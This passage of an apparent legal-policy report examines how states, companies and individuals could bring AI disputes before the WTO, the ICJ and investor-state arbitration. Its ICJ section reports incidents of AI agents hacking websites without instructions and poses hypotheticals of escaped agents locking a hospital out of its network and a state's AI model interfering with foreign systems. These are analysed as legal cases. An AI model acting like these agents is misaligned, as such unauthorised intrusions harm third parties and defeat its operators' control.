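Repeated complaints at least make a government keep explaining its rule, and they sometimes precede a change to it. In 2020 China told the committee that it had abandoned a planned rule on insurers' computer systems, though perhaps for reasons other than the complaints. None of the digital concerns has led to litigation. Lachmann suggests this is partly because the appeals process no longer works and partly because the complaining government may want to adopt a similar rule later.

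China has since used the WTO's other bodies in the same way. *WTO: China slams EU's revised Cybersecurity Act* (Kanth, 2026) reports that in June 2026 China complained to the WTO's services council about an EU plan to identify "countries posing cybersecurity concerns" on non-technical grounds in 18 sectors.

### Litigation and its time limits

A government that wants a ruling has to start again with a formal request for consultations. The WTO's dispute rules set a deadline for nearly every step after that.

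| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Consultations | The accused government must reply within 10 days and start talks within 30. After 60 days without a settlement, the complainant can request a panel |
| Creating a panel | The accused government can block the first request but not the second |
| Panel report | Six months after the parties or the WTO's head have chosen the panellists, and no more than nine months after the panel's creation |
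| Appeal | 60 days, or 90 at most |
| Compliance | A "reasonable period", normally up to 15 months |
| Retaliation | The WTO authorises it within 30 days after that period ends. If the loser disputes the amount, arbitrators have 60 days to set it |

On this timetable, a case should take about a year, or 15 months with an appeal. Three cases about contested bans took much longer. ("EC" stands for the European Communities, the EU's former name at the WTO.)

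| Case | Complainants | What the defendant kept out | From request to final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Gambling | Antigua and Barbuda | Online betting from abroad | March 2003 to April 2005 |
| EC–Biotech | United States, Canada, Argentina | Genetically modified crops and foods | May 2003 to September 2006 |
| EC–Seal Products | Canada, Norway | Most products made from seals | November 2009 to May 2014 |

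Delay favours the defendant because WTO remedies generally apply only to the future. A company that lost four years of sales to an unlawful ban receives no compensation for those losses. Its government can only demand that the ban end and, if it continues, retaliate by raising tariffs or withdrawing other trade benefits. The retaliation must match the ban's ongoing harm.

Trade retaliation works badly for small countries. The United States did not comply after losing US–Gambling to Antigua. Antigua asked to impose $3.4 billion a year in retaliation, and arbitrators allowed $21 million. The WTO gave final authorisation in January 2013, almost ten years after the complaint. Tariffs on American goods would mainly have hurt Antiguans, so the WTO let Antigua suspend its protection of American intellectual property instead, but Antigua has not done so.

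### Blocked appeals and the interim arrangement

The WTO's Appellate Body is meant to have seven members, three of whom hear each appeal. New appointments need a consensus of WTO governments, and the United States blocked them, arguing that the Appellate Body had created obligations that governments never accepted and had ignored its 90-day limit for deciding appeals. In December 2019 the terms of two of the last three members ended, and the body could no longer hear new appeals.

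A panel report cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can stop the case by appealing to a body with no members. Lawyers call this appealing "into the void".

In 2020 the EU, China and a group of other members set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Participants promise to send appeals in disputes among themselves to three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten. The arbitrators also have 90 days to issue an award, which is binding, unless the parties agree to more time. Japan and the United Kingdom joined later, but the United States has not.

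The arrangement has worked in at least one important technology dispute. In July 2025 arbitrators ruled for the EU on the main point of its case against Chinese court orders that stopped patent owners from suing abroad. China could therefore get a binding decision in a challenge to the AI Act, but the United States could get one only if the EU chose not to appeal.

### A ban on reading pupils' emotions

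The AI Act prohibits systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Soprana (2024), in *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT*, argues that the Act's bans could conflict with WTO rules on both products and services. No WTO panel has considered the question.

Suppose Brazil bans AI tutoring systems that infer pupils' emotions. The ban shuts out a Japanese system that uses a laptop camera to infer when a child is bored or frustrated and adjusts the lesson. Japan asks for a panel to rule on the ban.

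Japan must first establish whether it is exporting a good or a service. A tablet with the tutor installed is a good, so the TBT Agreement and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) could apply. If Brazilian schools subscribe to a website that the company runs from Osaka, the company is selling them a service, which comes under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). A downloaded program could be either, and WTO members have never agreed which. *The WTO Disciplines and Trade in Products Powered by Artificial Intelligence* argues that AI products are still subject to WTO law despite this uncertainty. That is probably right, but Japan would have much weaker rights if the tutor were classed as a service.

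The main rules on goods apply to every product, but under the GATS a member has to open its market only for the services it has listed, and on the terms it has listed. About 30% of members' market access commitments on cross-border services have no limitations, according to *Data-Driven Platform as Service*. If Brazil had made no commitment on online education, Japan could do little except complain that Brazil treated another country's tutors better than Japan's.

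But governments sometimes promise more than they realise. The United States had listed "other recreational services", and in US–Gambling it argued that it had never meant to include betting. The Appellate Body held that the listing covered betting. It also held that a total ban counted as a numerical limit of zero, which broke the promise. Many governments made their lists in the 1990s, so an old promise on computer services might cover an AI tutor.

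For the tablet, Japan would prefer to use the TBT Agreement, which applies to "technical regulations", meaning mandatory rules that set the characteristics of identifiable products. A rule that no tutor may contain emotion inference probably qualifies, and Soprana considers the AI Act a technical regulation too. But in EC–Seal Products, the Appellate Body held that the seal ban was not a technical regulation, because it depended mainly on who had hunted the seal and why. By similar reasoning, a ban that allowed the same software in a clinic but not in a classroom might fall outside the TBT Agreement, though Japan could still use the GATT.

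**Discrimination.** Japan would have an easy case if Brazilian companies could go on selling emotion-reading tutors. Its case would be harder if the ban were neutral but affected only imports, because all the camera-based tutors came from Japan and Brazilian tutors judged pupils only by their answers. The panel would compare the products' features, uses and buyers to decide whether the two kinds of tutor are "like" products. If they are, the TBT Agreement allows the ban only if its harm to imports comes entirely from a legitimate regulatory distinction. Distinguishing tutors by whether they read emotions seems legitimate, provided that Brazil does so even-handedly.

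**Less restrictive measures.** Japan would then argue that Brazil could reach its goal with less damage to trade. It might propose parental consent, an accuracy test, or letting the company sell its tutor with the emotion feature removed. An alternative counts only if Brazil could realistically adopt it and it would protect pupils equally well, which depends largely on how Brazil describes its goal. An accuracy test might be enough if Brazil is worried that the system guesses wrongly, but not if it believes that no machine should monitor a child's feelings at school. Removing the feature would satisfy either goal, so Brazil would be wise to ban only the feature.

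The TBT Agreement requires governments to base their rules on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. Azevedo reports that the main committee on AI standards, run jointly by the standards bodies ISO and IEC, had published 31 standards by August 2024 and was preparing 36 more. These cover topics such as terminology, risk management and testing. Brazil could argue that a standard on managing an AI system's risks is inappropriate for the purpose of its rules, because the standard does not determine whether a school should use the system at all.

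Guidelines from respected international bodies may not count as standards either. Australia defended its plain packaging for cigarettes by citing guidelines adopted under the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, but the panel held that they did not meet the definition of a standard.

### Public morals and national security

If the ban violated the GATT or the GATS, Brazil could invoke the public morals exception, which lets a state restrict trade to protect its society's standards of right and wrong. The TBT Agreement has no such exception, but its list of legitimate goals is open-ended, so Brazil could make much the same argument there.

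The exception has three requirements. The ban must aim to protect public morals. It must be necessary for that aim, so the argument about alternatives applies here too. Brazil must also not apply the ban in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or disguises a restriction on trade.

Governments have done well on the first two parts. In US–Gambling, the panel accepted that public morals vary with time and place, and the Appellate Body found that the American laws were necessary to deal with dangers such as fraud and underage betting. In EC–Seal Products, the Appellate Body accepted that the EU's ban was necessary because Europeans had moral objections to how hunters killed seals. Canada objected that the EU tolerated similar suffering in slaughterhouses and other hunts, but the Appellate Body replied that a government need not treat every similar moral concern alike. So Japan could not defeat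 Brazil's ban just by pointing out that Brazilian shops use cameras to read customers' moods.

Both defendants then lost on the third part because of their exceptions. An American law appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races. The EU exempted seals hunted by Inuit communities, but the Inuit of Greenland could use the exemption far more easily than those of Canada. The EU kept its ban and rewrote the exemptions in 2015.

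Brazil should therefore be careful with exemptions. If it allowed emotion inference "for safety", and the only company to benefit was a Brazilian one that watches pupils' faces during exams, it could lose an otherwise strong case. It would also need evidence that the moral concern was real. The EU relied heavily on the text and legislative history of its ban, and the findings of a citizens' assembly might also count as evidence.

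The security exception would be much less useful. It mainly covers nuclear materials, military supplies, and war or any other "emergency in international relations". In 2019 a panel in a case between Ukraine and Russia held that panels can check whether such an emergency exists, and Brazil has no such emergency with Japan. The United States insists that each government must judge its own security interests. When panels rejected that argument in December 2022, in cases about American steel and aluminium tariffs, it appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the appeals.

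### Bans that rest on disputed science

Brazil could instead argue that emotion inference does not work, or that constant monitoring harms children. The case would then depend more on evidence, as EC–Biotech did. From June 1999 to August 2003, the EU approved no new genetically modified crops or foods, although no law had suspended approvals. Six member states also banned products that the EU had already approved.

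The panel took advice from scientific experts and wrote more than 1,000 pages, but it did not decide whether genetically modified food is safe. It found that the EU had caused "undue delay" in its approvals, and that the national bans lacked the risk assessments required by the WTO's agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health. The EU did not appeal, and it settled with Canada in 2009 and Argentina in 2010.

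That agreement would not apply to tutoring software, and the TBT Agreement has no equally strict duty to carry out a risk assessment, so Brazil would have more freedom than the EU had. Delay could still be a problem, because the TBT Agreement requires governments to complete their product checks as quickly as possible. A country that made foreign AI systems wait indefinitely for a licence might be in much the same position as the EU.

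The EU also invoked an environmental treaty, the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety. The panel held that it did not have to take the protocol into account, because some WTO members, including the United States, had not joined it. On this reasoning, a government could not rely on the Council of Europe's AI convention to justify a ban against a country outside it.

### AI and source code in digital trade agreements

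Some governments have begun to include provisions on AI in separate trade agreements. In 2024, Azevedo counted five agreements with specific AI provisions, four of them digital economy agreements. Most of the provisions encourage cooperation on safe and ethical AI. The agreement between the United Kingdom and Singapore covers the most topics, including technical standards, the transparency of algorithms and joint testing.

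These promises are difficult to enforce even where the agreement has a dispute procedure. Singapore, Chile and New Zealand, for example, agreed in 2020 only to "endeavour to promote" ethical frameworks for AI. A government that made even a feeble effort could say that it had complied.

Rules on source code are more precise. The 2020 trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars governments from demanding a program's source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of selling the program. But regulators may require the code for a specific investigation or inspection. One government can take another to a panel over this rule, and the loser cannot appeal.

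China had no such agreement to invoke against the AI Act, and having one might not have helped. The EU said its regulators would have to give reasons each time they asked for code, which resembles the exception for specific investigations. A law that made every AI company hand over its code before selling anything would be a much clearer breach.

Other agreements leave the subject out or make it unenforceable. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, whose members include China, Japan and Australia, excludes its whole chapter on electronic commerce from dispute settlement. A wider group of WTO members finished a draft agreement on electronic commerce in 2024 without a rule on source code, after the United States withdrew its support for such a rule.

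### American tariff threats against EU digital rules

The United States has increasingly used tariff threats instead of litigation. Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974 lets the government investigate foreign practices and respond with tariffs. A practice can qualify without breaking a treaty if the government finds it "unreasonable" and a burden on American commerce.

On 21 July 2026, 25 members of Congress urged President Trump to open trade investigations into Europe's technology rules (Foo, 2026, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*). According to *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), they targeted the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms treat their competitors, and the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission is investigating Grok.

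Two days later the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. It found that Google had favoured its own services in search results and had stopped app developers from steering customers to cheaper offers elsewhere. On 24 July Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and announced a Section 301 investigation (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). The same day he said he expected to impose high tariffs as soon as possible, the Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported (Feng (冯), *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*, 2026). Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* reports that he has also threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries that plan new digital services taxes.

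By early December the dispute over digital rules remained unresolved, but the latest US tariff proposal was based on manufacturing capacity. In November the US Trade Representative's office, USTR (2026), found that 14 economies had built up too much of it. Euronews' *US proposes new tariffs on 14 major trading partners, the EU included* (2026) lists the targets. The proposed rate for EU goods is 15%, and the public can comment until 5 January 2027, according to Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026). The EU could face these tariffs even if it repealed every digital rule that the US opposes, though either side could still bring those rules into the negotiations.

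Threatening a tariff lets a large economy act quickly and without first persuading a WTO panel. Trump responded to the Google fine within a day, whereas a WTO case would have taken years, and the United States might have lost it. The United States could have argued that the Digital Markets Act discriminates because most of the companies it covers are American, and the EU would have answered that it covers them because they are large. But a trade consultant, Yan Guangpu, told Feng that the European exporters hurt by a tariff may have little to do with technology. Most countries could not use this method, since a tariff imposed by a small economy such as Antigua would put little pressure on the EU.

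The EU could challenge Section 301 tariffs at the WTO, as China did in 2018. The United States defended those tariffs under the public morals exception, arguing that Chinese practices such as the theft of trade secrets violated American standards of right and wrong. In September 2020 the panel ruled that the United States had not shown how the tariffs would protect those standards. The United States appealed the following month, but the case remains unresolved because the WTO's Appellate Body has too few members to hear appeals.

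## The International Court of Justice and harm that crosses borders

Unlike a trade panel, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) can hear a state's claim that an AI system run from abroad has injured its people. Most of the law it would need already exists, because judges and arbitrators have for decades held governments responsible for failing to control dangerous activities on their territory. The main obstacle is that the United States and China have both largely kept themselves outside the court's jurisdiction.

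Some recent incidents come close to the kind of case the court might hear. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI compromised Hugging Face, a company that develops computational tools. Two months later it emerged that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in the spring, and that another had hacked an Australian government website without instructions. Tsvetelina van Benthem lists these incidents in *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty*, a 2026 post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, and notes that they have so far involved companies and governments rather than disputes between states, but expects this could change.

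### Routes to the court

Suppose Australia wanted to sue the United States over the hacked website. The two governments could sign a special agreement to send this one case to the court, but the United States would have little reason to sign. Australia's standing declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction would not help, because the United States has not had one since 1986.

That leaves treaty clauses. The United States is still a party to many treaties that send disputes to the ICJ, such as its 1953 commercial treaty with Japan. But the claim has to be about the treaty that contains the clause, and a treaty on trade and foreign companies is a poor fit for a claim about a runaway AI agent. China is even harder to sue. It has no declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction, it usually opts out of ICJ clauses when it joins a treaty, and it has never been a party to a contested case there.

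About 75 of the UN's 193 members have standing declarations accepting the Court's jurisdiction, including Germany, Japan, India and the Netherlands. The United Kingdom is the only permanent member of the Security Council among them. Many declarations contain exceptions, and each side in a case can rely on the exceptions in the other's declaration. The British declaration, for example, excludes any dispute unless the other state notified the United Kingdom of it in writing at least six months before suing.

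A state that cannot sue the United States might sue another state instead. If an American company's AI agent ran on servers in Ireland, which has declared that it accepts the court's jurisdiction, the injured state could accuse Ireland of failing to supervise the data centre. The claim would fail if the judges first had to decide that the United States had broken the law. In 1995 the court refused to rule on Portugal's complaint about an oil treaty between Australia and Indonesia because it would first have had to decide whether Indonesia had acted lawfully, and Indonesia had not consented to its jurisdiction.

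Arguments about jurisdiction can also take years. Nicaragua sued Germany in March 2024 over its support for Israel in Gaza. In September 2026 Germany was still asking the judges to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction, according to AFP's *Germany urges top UN court to toss out Gaza genocide case* (2026).

### The duty of due diligence

Due diligence is a state's duty to take reasonable steps to stop activities under its control from seriously harming other states. Three decisions, the first by arbitrators and the others by the ICJ, established most of what the duty involves.

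| Decision | What happened | Rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trail Smelter (United States and Canada, 1938 and 1941) | Fumes from a private Canadian smelter damaged farms and forests in Washington State | A state may not permit a use of its territory that causes serious injury by fumes in another state | Canada had to pay compensation, and the smelter had to control its emissions |
| Corfu Channel (United Kingdom v. Albania, 1949) | Mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed more than 40 sailors | A state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states | Albania had to pay about £844,000 |
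| Pulp Mills (Argentina v. Uruguay, 2010) | Uruguay authorised a pulp mill on a river it shares with Argentina | A state must regulate and supervise public and private operators, and assess the impact of risky projects beforehand | The court declared that Uruguay had failed to notify and negotiate properly, but the mill stayed open |

Suppose a British company releases AI agents onto the internet to look for software flaws. The agents break into a Dutch hospital network and lock the staff out for a week, and several patients die. Both countries have declarations, so the Netherlands gives the required six months' notice and sues the United Kingdom.

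Britain would probably begin by denying that the duty of due diligence covers digital activity. In 2021 it told the UN that state practice had not yet established a binding rule of due diligence in cyberspace, and the United States took a similar view. The Dutch government had said in 2019 that due diligence was a legal obligation in cyberspace. The Netherlands would have the stronger precedent in Corfu Channel, where the court relied on general principles rather than anything specific to mines. Britain could reply that most of the later cases are about the environment.

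The Netherlands would have to show that the harm was serious and that Britain knew of the danger or should have known. A few hours without email would not be serious enough, but deaths in a hospital clearly would. In *Corfu Channel*, the United Kingdom could not prove who had laid the mines, but the court allowed it to rely on circumstantial evidence because the direct evidence was under Albania's control. Albania had been watching the strait closely, and naval experts appointed by the court concluded that its lookouts should have noticed the minelaying. If the British company had reported a similar escape to its regulator a few months earlier, the Netherlands could argue that Britain had been warned.

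Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, explains that under the court's recent opinion on climate change, states must meet a higher standard of conduct when a harm is more probable or more serious. So a government would have to supervise an AI agent that can break into computer networks more closely than a program that recommends films.

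Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) take this reasoning much further in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, arguing that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction, even though scientists disagree about how likely that is. Their argument combines the right to life with the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty does not justify delaying action against grave and irreversible harm. They argue that the danger need not be imminent, since in 2022 the UN Human Rights Committee considered threats to life from rising seas that were 10 to 15 years away. But much of their support for precaution comes from environmental law, and they acknowledge that exactly what the principle requires is disputed. A court could accept that governments must investigate the risk of extinction without accepting that they must ban anything.

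**Failure to act.** A state can satisfy its duty to prevent cross-border harm even if the harm occurs. Britain would win if it had made suitable rules, checked that the company followed them and responded to warnings. It would probably lose if it had no rules for such agents or did not enforce the rules it had. In Pulp Mills, the court also required an impact assessment where a project might cause significant harm across a border, but left each state to decide what the assessment should contain. The Netherlands could argue that testing an agent before its release is the equivalent for AI. No treaty specifies which tests are enough, so the two sides would probably compare British practice with the rules in other countries.

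### Private companies and state responsibility

The company's conduct would not automatically count as Britain's. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which the ICJ often follows, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own officials and agencies. It is also responsible for the conduct of private parties when they exercise governmental authority, when they act on its instructions or under its direction or control, or when the state later adopts their conduct as its own.

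Paying or equipping a private group does not by itself make a state responsible for the group's conduct. In 1986 the ICJ found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels in Nicaragua. But it did not attribute all of the rebels' conduct to the United States, because the evidence did not show that the United States had effective control of the operations in which they committed abuses. Under this test, a government would not become responsible for everything an AI company did just because it licensed the company or bought its products.

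The answer changes if the government runs the system itself. EJIL: Talk! raises the case of a state that uses an AI model for cyberdefence, and the model interferes with another state's systems without its operators' knowledge. The state could hardly blame the software, since its own armed forces or agencies would have deployed it. But the operators did not intend to attack anyone, so the judges might have to decide whether the rule protecting sovereignty requires intent. The 2001 articles contain no general requirement of intent, so the answer depends on the rule in question.

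If the agent is private, the Netherlands would therefore accuse Britain of failing to regulate it. Foster calls the duty to regulate private actors the "golden thread" of the climate opinion, in which the court said that a state may be responsible if it fails to limit emissions by companies under its jurisdiction. Druzin and colleagues make the same point about human rights law, which puts no direct legal duty on an AI company but requires the state to protect lives, including those in other countries, from what the company does.

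### Causation and remedies

To win compensation, the Netherlands would have to prove that Britain failed to act and that this failure led to the deaths. The second could be the hardest part of the case. In 2007 the ICJ held that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but awarded no compensation for it because nobody had shown with enough certainty that action by Serbia would have averted the massacre. Britain could similarly argue that the agents would have passed any reasonable safety test. The Netherlands would need evidence that such a test, or an order to shut the agents down after the earlier escape, would probably have protected the hospital.

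The court has sometimes been more flexible about proof of the amount of damage. In 2022 it ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for damage during its military intervention there, although many records were missing and the court could estimate some losses only roughly. Hospital logs would probably give the Netherlands better evidence than Congo had, at least of what happened on the Dutch side of the border.

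If the Netherlands won, the court could order Britain to stop the breach and, if the circumstances called for it, to guarantee that it would not happen again. It could also award compensation or, as in Pulp Mills, decide that a public finding of the breach was enough. It would be less likely to design a safety regime for the company. The Trail Smelter arbitrators set detailed rules for operating the smelter, but Canada and the United States had asked them to decide what measures it should adopt.

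### Interim orders and compliance

A contested case usually takes several years, so a state facing immediate danger can ask the court for interim orders, called provisional measures. The state must show that the court probably has jurisdiction, that the rights it claims are plausible, and that those rights face a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm. An AI company's plan to publish a dangerous model for anyone to download might meet the last requirement, because nobody could recall the copies.

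The court can act fast. In March 1999, one day after Germany applied, it ordered the United States to try to delay the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen. Arizona executed him on the day of the order. In 2001 the court held that its interim orders are legally binding, but governments can still ignore them, as Russia did when the court ordered it in March 2022 to suspend its invasion of Ukraine.

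Constanze Schulte's 2004 study of the court's decisions found that states had generally complied with final judgments, but less consistently with interim orders. After the court awarded the Aouzou Strip to Chad in 1994, Libya withdrew its troops within four months. Albania, by contrast, paid nothing for the Corfu Channel incident until the 1990s, when it settled for $2 million. This record may make the court look more effective than it is, because states that have consented to a case are more likely than others to accept the result.

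The winner can ask the Security Council to enforce a judgment, but any of the five permanent members can veto that. In 1986, the court ruled that the United States must stop supporting the contras and compensate Nicaragua. The United States vetoed a resolution calling for compliance later that year. A state that managed to win an AI case against the United States or China would face the same problem.

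### Arbitration at the Permanent Court of Arbitration

States that distrust the ICJ can agree to arbitrate instead. Despite its name, the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague is an office that supports arbitrations, not a standing court. Companies can be parties to these arbitrations, so the Netherlands could bring a claim directly against the AI developer if the developer agreed.

Arbitration still requires consent. China had accepted compulsory procedures by joining the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, so the Philippines could start an arbitration over the South China Sea in 2013. China refused to take part and still rejects the 2016 award. The Trail Smelter arbitration went better because both governments wanted an answer, and Canada had already agreed to pay $350,000 for earlier damage.

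### The 2025 climate opinion

An advisory opinion, a court's non-binding answer to a legal question from an authorised international body, does not require a consenting defendant. The UN General Assembly can put any legal question to the ICJ, but a single state cannot, so a government that wants an opinion has to persuade other governments to support the request. Hofbauer (2023), in *Not Just a Participation Trophy?*, asks whether such opinions can protect interests that all states share, given that ordinary litigation is built around each state's own interests. The ICJ's climate opinion of July 2025 is the most relevant test of this so far.

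The campaign for an advisory opinion began in 2019 with 27 law students at the University of the South Pacific, according to the Toda Peace Institute. They persuaded the government of Vanuatu, a Pacific island state, to take up the idea. The UN General Assembly's *Request for an advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* had 132 sponsors, including the United Kingdom, Norway and Singapore, but not the United States. The Assembly adopted the request without a vote on 29 March 2023.

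The UN General Assembly asked the Court what states must do under international law to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions, and what the legal consequences are for states that have caused significant harm, especially to small islands and to present and future generations. States and international organisations submitted written and oral statements, and the judges answered unanimously on 23 July 2025, 28 months after the request.

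As Foster explains, the court held that all states have a duty under general international law, in addition to any treaty obligations, to prevent significant harm to the climate by acting with due diligence. It rejected several governments' argument that the climate treaties alone determine what states must do about climate change. The duty still applies to the United States, even though it has left the Paris Agreement. Any state, even one that has suffered no special injury, may hold another responsible for a breach, but a state that claims reparation must prove causation.

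On 20 May 2026 the General Assembly adopted a resolution that welcomed the opinion as "an authoritative contribution to the clarification of existing international law" and called on all states to comply (Le Moli (2026), in *The Right to Health in the Age of Climate Accountability*). An earlier draft had proposed an international register of climate damage, but the proposal was removed. Verfassungsblog's *Once the Lawyers Move In, You Know the Problem Is Serious* (2026), an interview with three Cambridge climate lawyers, attributes the removal to opposition from major fossil-fuel exporters. It also mentions reports that the Trump administration had urged governments to press Vanuatu to withdraw the whole resolution. The adopted text instead asks the UN Secretary-General to report on ways to advance compliance, without implying that any state is responsible for damage.

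Judges have used the opinion more than diplomats have. In January 2026 a Dutch court relied on it when ordering the Netherlands to act on climate adaptation for the Caribbean island of Bonaire, though the government has appealed. Courts in Canada and Mexico and the European Court of Human Rights have also cited it. But Tabak (2026), in *What Impact for the ICJ’s Ambitious Climate Case*, finds little change in policy. At the UN climate conference in November 2025, Saudi Arabia called any discussion of the opinion a "red line", and the final decision did not mention the opinion. Tabak attributes this partly to the wider attack on international law and partly to poor coordination, since many countries' negotiators arrived without enough help from the lawyers who had worked on the case. She thinks it is too early to judge the opinion's long-term effect.

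### A possible opinion on AI

No government is known to have proposed asking the ICJ for an opinion on AI. The Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) asks governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on forbidden AI uses and behaviour. *Autonomous weapons*, an academic work, comes closer to such a proposal by arguing that the court will eventually have to rule on the legality of these weapons.

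A request for an advisory opinion, modelled on the climate request, might ask what states must do to prevent AI systems under their jurisdiction from seriously harming other states, and what legal consequences follow if they fail. The United States and China could not veto the request in the General Assembly, but they could lobby against it or weaken it. *Three Goals of States as They Seek Advisory Opinions from ITLOS*, which discusses requests to the law of the sea tribunal, warns that a request may never be made, or may differ from what its sponsors wanted.

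The court could usefully settle whether due diligence applies to digital harm, a question on which Britain and the Netherlands have disagreed. It could also say whether governments must assess dangerous systems before release, warn other states about an escaped agent, and supervise private developers. National judges could then use those answers in cases outside the ICJ's jurisdiction. Because the duty would come from general international law, it would apply even to states that had signed no AI treaty.

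An advisory opinion could not establish whether a particular company's AI agent attacked a hospital, and the court may decline a request that is really an attempt to decide a dispute between two states without their consent. It might therefore decline to say whether China is responsible for distillation by its companies. The judges also could not determine how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. On climate, they could rely on decades of assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose main summaries governments approve line by line, but the UN created a scientific panel on AI only in 2025.

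Asking the Court for an advisory opinion could also backfire. In 1994 the General Assembly voted 78 to 43, with 38 abstentions, to ask whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was ever lawful. Two years later, the judges split seven to seven, and their president's casting vote decided that it would generally be unlawful. They said they could not decide whether it would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, in which a state's survival was at stake. A government racing to build superintelligence might well describe its own situation that way. If the judges were just as divided over AI, that government could cite their uncertainty as permission to continue.

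## Claims by companies and complaints by individuals

Companies and individuals cannot bring cases at the International Court of Justice or the WTO, but some can start proceedings elsewhere without their government's help. A foreign investor can often take a government to binding arbitration. A person harmed by a foreign AI company usually has weaker options, such as mediation that the company can decline.

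### From notice to award

Investor-state arbitration allows a foreign investor to bring a claim directly against a government under an investment treaty. *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration* (Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi, 2026) puts the number of such treaties at more than 2,500. In most of them, each government consents in advance to claims by investors from the other country. The UN's trade and development agency, UNCTAD, counts 1,463 known cases by the end of 2025, including at least 56 filed that year (*Update on investor–State arbitrations*, 2026). Some cases are confidential, so the real total is probably higher.

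Suppose a Japanese company builds a data centre in Peru and obtains a licence to run an AI system there that decides who gets a loan. Two years later, Peru bans automated loan decisions. The two countries have an investment treaty, so the company could proceed as follows:

1. It sends Peru a notice of dispute. Treaties usually then require several months of negotiation.
2. If the talks fail, it files for arbitration, often at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), which is part of the World Bank Group.
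3. Each side normally picks one arbitrator. They agree on a third, or an outside official appoints one.
4. The tribunal decides whether it has jurisdiction, and in particular whether the company has an investment that the treaty protects.
5. The tribunal decides whether Peru broke the treaty and how much it owes. Tribunals usually award money and rarely tell a government to change its law.
6. The loser cannot appeal just because the tribunal got the facts or the law wrong. An ICSID committee can annul an award only on narrow grounds, such as a serious breach of procedure.
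7. If Peru does not pay, the company can ask courts in other countries to enforce the award. Members of the ICSID Convention must treat the sum as if their own courts had ordered it in a final judgment. For awards made outside ICSID, the company would rely on the New York Convention, which lets courts refuse on a few grounds. In either case it must find Peruvian property that has no immunity, which rules out embassies and most other public assets.

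Peru could therefore lose the case and still keep its ban, but the ban might be expensive. UNCTAD's *Recent trends in investor–State arbitration cases* (2025) reports that about 60% of all cases have involved claims of $100 million or more.

### What counts as an AI investment

Many AI companies would have trouble establishing jurisdiction. *Subject-Matter Jurisdiction Issues in AI-Related Investment Treaty Cases* (Eftekhar, 2026) explains that a tribunal must find property that the host country's law recognises and the treaty covers. The tribunal also looks for the usual features of an investment: a commitment of money or other resources, some duration, risk, an expectation of profit and a contribution to the local economy.

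The data centre in Peru would easily qualify as a protected investment. The company's algorithms and training data might not, because most legal systems do not treat data as something a person can own. The company would probably describe them as trade secrets, which many treaties cover. No published award has decided whether data is a protected investment, but a pending case against Canada, *Einarsson*, may decide this. The case concerns seismic data from oil exploration, which a Canadian court has found to be protected by copyright.

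A company that only offers a chatbot over the internet is in a much weaker position. Eftekhar doubts that it has an investment at all if it has no servers, licence or government contract in the country, since collecting subscription fees looks more like ordinary cross-border trade. Lightfoot and colleagues are more optimistic. They think local users and revenue might help establish a connection, but they see a risk that tribunals would treat such a company as a trader. Governments that make foreign companies store data locally may be weakening their own position, because this forces the companies to build data centres, and a company with a data centre can sue much more easily.

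An investor can also lose treaty protection by breaking the host country's law. If the loan system's developers had trained it on data they collected illegally in Peru, Peru could argue that the treaty never protected the system.

### Unfair treatment and indirect expropriation

Eftekhar (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Disputes in Investment Treaty Arbitrations*, concentrates on two claims that AI companies might make.

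Unfair treatment would breach the duty to give investors "fair and equitable treatment". Nearly 95% of investment treaties contain this duty, and investors invoke it in more than 80% of cases (Schaugg, 2026, *What Does the International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*). Tribunals often ask whether the government frustrated the investor's legitimate expectations. Eftekhar gives the example of a company that invests in a country with no AI law, where the government later classifies its product as high-risk and imposes expensive obligations.

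The company's claim would be strongest if Peru had made it a specific promise. If its licence had guaranteed ten years of automated lending, the company could argue that it built the data centre because of that guarantee. The claim would be much weaker if Peru had only lacked a law on the subject, because tribunals have held that investors cannot expect the law to stay exactly as it was. An AI company investing today would also struggle to argue that it had not expected regulation.

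Indirect expropriation means that a government leaves the investor as the legal owner but destroys most of the investment's value. Eftekhar suggests that a rule forcing a company to reveal its algorithm could have this effect if competitors could then copy it. A ban could too, but a tribunal would consider how much of the business survived, and the company in Peru might be able to rent its servers to someone else. The ban would also have to last. Lightfoot and colleagues suggest that a one-week block on several social networks in Sri Lanka might have been too short, and Malaysia's block on Grok lasted only 12 days. xAI could not have brought such a claim directly anyway, because the United States has no investment treaty with Malaysia.

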